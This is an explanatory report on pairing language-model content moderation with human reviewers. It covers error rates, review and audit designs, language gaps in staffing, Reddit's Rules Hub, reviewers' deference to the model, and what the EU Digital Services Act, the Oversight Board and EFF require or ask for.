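Real reviewers would lower recall slightly. Suppose they wrongly clear 5% of the true violations and uphold 10% of the wrongful flags. The platform then removes about 17,200 violating posts and 1,500 permitted ones. Precision is 92%, and recall falls to 64%.

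Finding the missed violations by hand would be very slow. About one in every 109 of the 967,000 unflagged posts is a violation, so someone reading 100 posts an hour would find roughly one an hour, compared with 55 an hour among the flagged posts.

A better approach is to have reviewers start with the posts the model scores highest and continue below the usual threshold. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. But only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so reviewers would read 32,000 of every million tweets to find about 1,450 hateful ones, or about one in every 22 they read.

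Staffing can also make review unfair. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of review using the number of moderators X (formerly Twitter) had reported for each language. The simulated review meaningfully reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated". The simulation counts all hate that reaches reviewers as caught, so real results would probably be worse.

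### Ways to combine models and reviewers

Platforms can put human reviewers at several points in the process, and reviewers correct different mistakes at each point. The table uses the example above, with one reviewer per post.

| Design | Reviewing time | Wrongful flags | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all flags | 330 hours | Reverses most of them | Recovers none |
| Review uncertain cases | Depends on the cut-off | Reverses those the model was unsure about | Recovers some near the threshold |
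| Review on appeal | 7 hours, plus time for unfounded appeals, if 5% of wrongly flagged authors appeal | Reverses at most 740 of 14,800 | Recovers none unless people can contest a decision to leave a post up |
| Audit 10,000 random unflagged posts | 100 hours | Reverses none | Recovers about 92 and estimates the total |

Having a person review every flagged post protects its author best, especially if the post stays up until the review. At least one large platform, X, has worked roughly this way. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites X's 2024 transparency report as stating that software alone handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech.

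Reviewing only uncertain cases saves time but depends on a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty. Because models that reason before answering rarely give scores near the threshold, a team may need another signal, such as the split votes across rewordings described earlier. Reviewers will still miss the model's confident mistakes, for example if it always treats hatred of women as a personal quarrel.

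Relying on appeals takes the least staff time because users find the mistakes. But people who don't know the rules, don't speak the platform's main language or expect to lose may not appeal, even if the model makes more mistakes in their cases. A team that treats the number of successful appeals as its error rate will underestimate the harm to those groups.

Random audits correct few decisions directly, but they are the only design here that estimates how many violations the model misses. An audit of 10,000 unflagged posts would estimate the number of missed violations across all unflagged posts at about 8,900, plus or minus 1,800. To compare groups, the team needs a large enough sample from each and reviewers who know the dialects and communities concerned.

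A platform could also combine these designs. It could have people review flags for rules where context matters, remove clear spam automatically, allow appeals of any decision and audit a random sample every month. For disputed cases, *The Gray Area* suggests using several moderators or more experienced ones.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit lets each community choose how much moderation to leave to language models. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes the site's Rules Hub, which uses the models to judge whether a post breaks the "intent" of a rule. Moderators write the rules and choose whether the system sends suspected violations to their review queue, filters them or removes them automatically.

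Reddit's tool lets moderators test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and they can check the logs to see why the system acted. Reddit tried the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities, then made it available to newly created ones, and plans a wider release later in 2026. The company says the tool isn't ready to replace existing ones in larger or more complicated communities.

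The choice between flagging and automatic removal changes who has to deal with a mistake. If the system only flags posts, a moderator spends a few seconds on a wrongful flag. If it wrongly removes a post, the poster has to notice and complain, and a volunteer has to find time to respond.

A cautious community would first have moderators review the posts flagged under every rule, count how many flags they overturn, and allow automatic removal only for rules with very few reversals. Testing on old posts helps, but the past decisions may be wrong, particularly if a keyword filter made them. Neither check reveals the violations the system misses, so moderators would still have to read some unflagged posts.

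### Why reviewers come to agree with the model

Human review helps only if reviewers are willing to overrule the model. People often give too much weight to a computer's answer, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A moderation queue can encourage this bias by showing reviewers a post the model has already flagged, perhaps with a quoted rule and a plausible reason. Accepting the flag may also take only one click, while rejecting it may require an explanation.

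The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when corrections took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably.

Following the model's suggestions can also make reviewers fairer. Li, Tu and colleagues asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and businesses on a Chinese review site. Half of them saw suggestions that were labelled as coming from AI, but that the researchers had prepared using real moderators' judgments. The suggestions reduced most of the participants' biases towards the more powerful side, but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers deliberately made the suggestions good, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a biased model advises reviewers.

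Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not, but the evidence for it was much weaker when the participants were experts doing tasks from their own work. Professional moderators have that experience, but at 100 posts an hour they have 36 seconds per decision, so it would be risky to assume that they are immune.

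In the example of a million posts, reviewers who uphold 10% of wrongful flags leave about 1,500 mistakes in place. If deference to the model raises that share to 40%, they leave 5,900. The model would then seem more accurate in the platform's own figures, because reviewers would reverse fewer of its decisions. If the platform trains its next model on the reviewers' decisions, that model may learn these mistakes as correct answers.

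A team can measure deference by hiding the model's answer from some reviewers:

deference = Pr(uphold | wrongful flag, answer shown) − Pr(uphold | wrongful flag, answer hidden).

The reviewers who don't see the model's answer need a mix of flagged and unflagged posts, or they will guess that the model flagged everything. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 wrongful flags in each condition, by the formula used earlier for comparing groups. The team also needs an independent panel to decide which flags were wrongful. If deference is high, reviewers can record their own decision before they see the model's.

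### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act allows software to make the first decision alone. Article 17 requires the platform to give the affected user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation in the decision.

Article 20 requires online platforms to offer a free electronic complaints system for at least six months after a decision. Authors can use it to contest a removal, and people who reported a post can contest a decision to leave it up. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt.

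The law's wording leaves some doubt about how closely a person must examine each complaint. A reviewer who glances at the model's answer and accepts it might technically comply without giving the user a real second opinion.

The Act also partly addresses the problem with averages. Article 15 requires platforms, again except small companies, to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate. Under Article 42, very large platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. The Act doesn't require them to do the same by dialect, by group of authors or by the group a post attacks.

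Enforcement is at an early stage. Tonneau and colleagues note that the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules.

### What the Oversight Board and EFF ask for

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, goes further than the Act. EFF wants human moderators to decide all appeals promptly and users to be able to supply context when they appeal. It also asks companies to use automation to help moderators instead of replacing them, to disclose when they use it, and to audit it regularly for bias, especially in less widely used languages and in conflict zones. It opposes laws that would in effect force platforms to automate moderation.

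The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, is more open to language models. It sees them as a way to reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers disturbing material. It also warns of bias, invented facts, and trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and has called for independent oversight and more data on performance. In an earlier paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the board asked platforms to keep testing their systems on the users most at risk.

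On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asked for evidence on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, which posts should go to a person, how appeals should work and how to audit the systems. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, responded with examples of coded hate, such as the juice box emoji used to mean Jews. It also complained that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with many followers.

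The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. If the Board publishes error rates by language and group, outsiders could begin to check whether the average improvement Meta reports extends to the users Meta's employees are worried about.
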